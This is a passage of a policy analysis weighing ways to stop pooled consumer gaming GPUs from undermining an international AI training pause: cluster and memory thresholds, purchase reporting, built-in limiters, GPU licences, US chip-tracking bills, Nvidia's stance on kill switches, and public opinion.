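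A threshold of 16 would close much of this gap. If the 3.4 million AI chips held by smaller companies and unknown owners each equal one H100, they could fill at most about 200,000 clusters that would have to register. The real number is probably far lower, since many of these chips sit in clusters of hundreds or thousands. Each site would still be a serious burden. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to the chips until manufacturers develop tamper-resistant ways to monitor them remotely. A university department with three servers of eight H100s each would have to move them to a monitored facility.

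The threshold hardly affects individual gamers. The draft treaty states it in two units, as 15,840 trillion FLOP/s and 253,440 trillion FLOP-bits per second. The second unit multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it processes. It is less favourable to gaming cards because it counts their fastest low-precision modes. The next table applies both measures to the RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, using its published speeds, launch price of about $2,000 and maximum power of 575 watts.

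| Unit | One RTX 5090 | Cards needed to match 16 H100s | Price of the cards | Power for the cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion FLOP/s, 16-bit with 32-bit running totals | 210 | 76 | $152,000 | 44 kilowatts |
| Trillion FLOP-bits per second | 6,704 | 38 | $76,000 | 22 kilowatts |

Nobody would reach the threshold by accident, because it takes 38 of these cards, and most homes couldn't power that many. Ordinary gamers are even further from it, because matching 16 H100s takes about 400 average gaming cards.

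However, some gatherings of gamers could cross the threshold. The draft counts chips in the same place as one cluster, even if nobody is using them to train AI. A gaming event where 400 people bring their own PCs would therefore have 16 H100-equivalents in one hall, and so would a very large internet café. A workable rule would need to exempt these cases or count gaming cards only when somebody links them to train a model.

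Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest two simpler ways to exempt hardware. Governments could classify some chips as AI chips and ignore the rest, as US export controls do, or they could ignore sites with only a few AI chips. They have doubts about the second option because several sites with a few thousand chips each could carry out a large training run together, so governments may have to monitor even relatively small data centres. They worry mainly about a well-resourced state breaking an agreement, and such a state would have better options than recruiting gamers to supply GPUs.

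### The memory threshold

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) confirms that clusters below the registration threshold could together exceed a proposed training cap. It suggests adding a memory threshold, so that a cluster would have to register if it had either more computing power than 16 H100s or more high-bandwidth memory than they contain (1,280 GB). MIRI estimates that this change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered clusters and require five times as many sites. These figures are uncertain because they come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to much larger runs than anyone has tried.

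The rule does not cover gaming PCs, for two reasons. Current gaming cards use GDDR, which is cheaper than high-bandwidth memory, a type made of stacked chips mounted right beside the processor. A single gaming card also has too little memory to reach the limit. An RTX 5090 has 32 GB, a fortieth of the limit.

The treaty's exact wording could still affect groups of gamers. MIRI says the limit applies to high-bandwidth memory, but the amended treaty text says "accelerator memory", which could include the memory on a gaming card. By that reading, 41 RTX 5090s would exceed the limit, as would a gaming event or internet café with about 130 PCs if their cards averaged 10 GB. Limiting only high-bandwidth memory would avoid this without weakening the rule against clusters of AI chips. The broader wording would cover pools of gaming cards at about a third of the size needed to reach the speed threshold,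 but inspectors would have to be able to find them.

Of the six options, the two thresholds give the most protection for the number of people affected. They apply to the hardware used in the largest internet runs, and most of its owners are organisations that could cope with an inspection.

### Reporting bulk purchases

A rule could require shops and distributors to report large orders of graphics cards, such as those for more than 20 top gaming cards. Twenty RTX 5090s would equal about four H100s and cost $40,000. The rule would not affect someone who buys one or two cards, but PC builders, film studios, universities and internet cafés would have to explain what they wanted the cards for.

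People already accept similar rules on purchases. Since 2006, Americans have had to show identification and sign a logbook to buy cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine, because criminals use it to make methamphetamine. During the graphics card shortage of 2021, many shops limited each customer to one. Gamers had good reason to welcome the limit, since it kept resellers and miners from buying the whole stock.

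Reporting would catch an organiser who buys 50,000 cards, the number in the middle estimate of a home pool, but not one who recruits 50,000 people who already own cards. It would therefore be useful mainly against a company or criminal group that wants to build its own cluster from gaming cards after a pause has made AI chips unavailable. Such a buyer could split its orders among shops, so governments would have to combine sellers' reports to notice.

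### Limits built into new cards

Nvidia has already tried to stop people from using gaming cards to mine cryptocurrency. In February 2021, when miners were buying so many cards that gamers struggled to find any, it launched the RTX 3060 with a limiter, built into the card and its software, that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed.

A month after the launch, Nvidia accidentally released a test version of its software that disabled the limiter. The company put a stronger limiter in other new cards from May 2021, but by August a popular mining program had restored those cards to about 70% of full speed. In May 2022 another program removed the limit completely. Nvidia dropped the limiter in October 2022, a month after Ethereum stopped using miners.

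Gamers had little reason to object, because the limiter affected something most of them didn't do and was supposed to leave more cards for them. Nvidia also announced it before the cards went on sale. Restrictions on products people already own have been less popular. When Sony removed the option to install Linux from the PlayStation 3 in 2010, owners sued, and Sony eventually paid to settle.

A limiter on AI training would be harder to design than one on Ethereum mining, which was a single, fixed calculation. Training consists mostly of matrix multiplication, which cards also do when they run a finished model, including the small neural networks that many games now use to sharpen the picture. Slowing all matrix multiplication would spoil those games, and a limiter aimed only at training would have to recognise many different training programs, which their developers could keep changing.

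Manufacturers could instead restrict features that games hardly use. Nvidia already does this for commercial reasons. Its gaming cards run at half speed when they keep running totals in 32-bit precision, and it dropped the RTX 3090's fast connection between cards from the RTX 4090. It has also prohibited the use of its gaming-card software in data centres since 2017, except for blockchain work. A tighter limit on memory would do more to prevent training, but gamers want more memory, and so do people who edit video or run AI models at home.

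Even a perfect design limit would take effect slowly. Manufacturers ship about 40 million desktop cards a year, so after two years no more than about two-fifths of the 200 million gaming cards in use would have the limit, and a pool could use the rest. Under the middle estimate, a pool needs only 50,000 of the at least 25 million large-memory cards. Even if nine-tenths of those cards were limited, an organiser could form the pool by recruiting 2% of the remaining owners. Design limits would therefore do little for Buterin's pause. They make more sense for a halt lasting decades, because most of today's cards will eventually break.

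### Licences for every card

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat in the US Congress, intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The requirement apparently would not cover all GPUs. A system would check the licence before the chip could connect. Foster had already proposed time-limited licences to prevent the smuggling of high-end AI chips, and international cooperation on licensing GPUs, in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (2025).

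The effect on gamers would depend on how the bill defined "advanced". If it meant data-centre chips, gamers would be unaffected. If it used the speed threshold in US export controls, it would cover the RTX 4090 and 5090, which about 2.5 million people own by the earlier estimate from Steam's survey. Those two models account for only about a sixth of the combined speed of all large-memory gaming cards, so a pool could still recruit owners of the other cards.

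Requiring a licence for every card would affect about 200 million people. The middle pool has 50,000 members, so 4,000 people would need a licence for every one who might have joined. A weekly check would sometimes fail, and if one in a thousand did, 200,000 people would lose the use of their graphics cards each week. Existing cards have no lock, so the government would also have to ban their use without a licence and find anyone who broke the ban.

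Unlike the other options, licensing could also stop people from running released models at home. That would be valuable if a released model proved too dangerous for anyone to run. But licensing wouldn't affect unlocked cards, which anyone determined to misuse a model could buy second-hand.

The estimated leakage doesn't justify rules on personal GPUs under Buterin's pause, which would be almost exactly as strong with the middle pool running as without it. A government enforcing a strict training cap has more reason to worry, but it could act first against the pool's organisers and the company or server that coordinates it.

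### Export controls and chip-tracking bills

US export controls already treat some gaming cards as sensitive technology. The RTX 4090 has been controlled since 2023, according to PC Gamer's *US senator announces a bill requiring geotracking in high end GPUs*. The newer, faster RTX 5090 also exceeds the controls' speed limit. Nvidia responded by selling slightly slower versions of both cards in China. A speed limit therefore changes what manufacturers make, but they reduce speed only as much as they have to.

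These export controls are weak evidence that people would accept domestic rules on personal GPUs. They restrict sales to China and some other countries, but an American who owns an RTX 4090 needs no permission to use it.

According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make exporters add security mechanisms, such as periodic location checks, to high-performance chips. The bill defined those chips by their export-control class, which PC Gamer pointed out included the RTX 4090.

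Congress quickly narrowed the bill. By 15 July 2025, a redraft of the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) exempted chips that companies don't market for AI data centres. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June as an addition to the annual defence bill, keeps this exemption and also leaves out every chip inside the United States. It states that it does not direct officials to require a kill switch, a mechanism that restricts where a chip works, or a physical hardware change for checking location.

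The two texts also differ in what the government would study. The marked-up draft from 2025 includes checking what chips are computing and changing how smuggled chips work, while Huizenga's list of subjects has neither. Both would be useful for a pause, so the bill has become less relevant to Buterin's plan as well as less threatening to gamers.

Other bills draw the line in the same place. The GAIN AI Act, a proposal to give American buyers priority for advanced chips, excludes products "not designed or marketed for data centers" in the text published by the Senate Banking Committee. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would put no duty on owners and would reward whistleblowers who report illegal exports. It passed the Senate unanimously, according to the Office of Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*. Ripon Advance's *Senate passes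 Rounds’ bill to crack down on smuggling of U.S. chips* dates the vote to 20 May and reports that the bill then went to the House.

The Chip Security Act was close to passing in early December 2026 but was not yet law. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that three export-control measures were moving into the defence bill. Newsroom America names the act as one of three chip bills that senators were considering for the defence bill in November. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, House and Senate leaders then agreed to include three such bills, which got the last approval they needed on 3 December from Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee. Scott had not signalled support before (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). A few days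 later, Senator Jim Banks was still urging the Senate to pass the legislation.

Gamers were probably only part of the reason the bill was narrowed, because chip companies had their own reasons to resist it. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But according to Foster's account in Newsroom America, Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. That suggests the obstacle is more political and commercial than technical, at least for data-centre chips.

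### Nvidia's refusal of kill switches

Nvidia has rejected the kind of lock that Buterin's pause would need. In August 2025, days after Chinese officials had questioned the company about possible backdoors in its chips, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its GPUs have no kill switches and should never have them. He argued that attackers could exploit any built-in way to disable a chip. His main precedent was the Clipper chip, encryption hardware that the US government proposed in 1993 with built-in access for the authorities. The proposal failed after researchers found flaws and the public objected.

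Reber distinguished such a lock from software that the owner chooses to install, like the feature that finds or wipes a lost phone. Nvidia has since moved towards requiring tracking for some data-centre chips. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets data-centre operators monitor their chips and can show where they are. The tool was mostly optional until 30 November 2026, when Nvidia said it would require it for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its data-centre GPUs, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*.

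Reporting a chip's location is much less drastic than switching it off, and the requirement doesn't apply to gaming cards. But it shows that Nvidia will accept controls on industrial chips under enough government pressure. Regulators enforcing a pause could use the location records even if no chip had a lock.

### What the polls ask

Surveys find support for restricting AI chips, but mostly when the restrictions apply to others. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reports a national survey by the Ronald Reagan Institute in which 57% of respondents wanted the US government to strictly limit sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% were opposed. Asked about the purpose of chip trade policy, 64% chose keeping China from gaining a military advantage in AI, and 24% chose letting American companies sell abroad.

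Buterin observes that export controls rest on trusting one's own side and distrusting the other. People who support export controls may therefore oppose a pause that also shuts down American data centres, and may be even less willing to accept controls on their own computers.

Polls about slowing AI itself are more relevant. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults, and 64% said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. This suggests that a pause on the leading companies could be popular, although the sponsor has a strong view and people often support a general idea more than a specific law.

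These questions are about foreign sales and the development of superhuman AI, not whether people would register a gaming PC, or let an international body switch it off, to make a pause work better. For a useful poll, pollsters would describe the pause, state how much leakage the extra rule would prevent, and then ask respondents about their own devices.

### Whether controls would spread to homes

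Buterin expects controls to stay off consumer hardware because a weekly signature would be a nuisance. In 2013 Microsoft announced a similar requirement for its new console, the Xbox One, which would have to connect to the internet every 24 hours or stop playing games. Customers were furious, and Microsoft abandoned the plan within weeks, months before the console went on sale.

That supports Buterin, but those customers could switch to Sony's rival console, which Sony advertised as needing no such check. If a law applied to every new graphics card, buyers could switch only to second-hand ones.

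A weekly signature might also be less annoying than he assumes. Most gaming PCs are online every day, and their software could fetch the signature without the owner noticing. Many games already need a connection to start. The requirement would be a much bigger problem for secure data centres that keep their machines off the internet, and those are the machines he wants to control. If people resisted, it would more likely be because they didn't want anyone to be able to turn off their computers.

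The opposite worry is that if people were seen getting around the controls, there would be pressure to extend them, and chip policy since 2025 gives this some support. Smuggling led to the Chip Security Act. After Chinese companies then rented chips in other countries, the US began requiring a licence on 19 November 2026 to ship advanced chips to data centres that supply those companies with a lot of compute. Nvidia made its location tool compulsory for foreign cloud companies 11 days later. MIRI's researchers also tightened their draft treaty by adding the memory threshold about five months after they published it.

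However, these extensions all applied to companies or to clusters of AI chips, and the chip-tracking bill moved away from gaming cards. Gamers vote, and they far outnumber the few cloud companies, which need Nvidia's goodwill. Extending controls to another type of company is also much cheaper than extending them to 200 million homes.

Pressure to end the exemption might be stronger in a real pause. Companies with billions of dollars' worth of idle chips would resent a pool of gaming GPUs that was allowed to train models, and they could demand that the government either stop it or let them restart. Frightened voters might also accept rules they would reject in normal times. If the pool then produced a model that did serious harm, the government would find it hard to keep defending the exemption.

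Before regulating owners, a government in that position could ban organised training pools, prosecute their organisers, block payments to members and lower the registration threshold for clusters. These measures would probably have stopped the training runs done on home computers so far. They would work less well against a pool with no central organiser, so a successful pool of that kind would threaten the exemption more than any number of small projects.

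In Buterin's design, the same signatures unlock every device, which is a better safeguard than inconvenience. If consumer cards had the lock too, anyone who started a pause would also switch off the world's gaming PCs. The international bodies would be much more reluctant to start one, and governments that wanted a usable pause would have a reason to exempt consumer cards. This safeguard would disappear if consumer cards had their own set of signatures.

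Legislation is also slow compared with the pause Buterin has in mind. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) complains that chips would not need security mechanisms until a year after the act became law. Rehman has no legal training but quotes the text that a House committee passed in March. If Congress passed the act in December 2026, the requirement could arrive 31 months after Cotton introduced the bill. Rehman calculates that stronger mechanisms might take about four years from passage. On that timetable, a one- or two-year pause would be over before a similar law on consumer cards took effect, unless the government used emergency powers.

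The longer a halt lasted, the more pressure there would be to regulate personal GPUs, and the harder it would be to keep an initial promise to leave them alone. Over decades, legislators would have plenty of time to write rules, each improvement in training methods would make gaming cards more dangerous, and manufacturers could replace nearly all the unlocked cards with locked ones.
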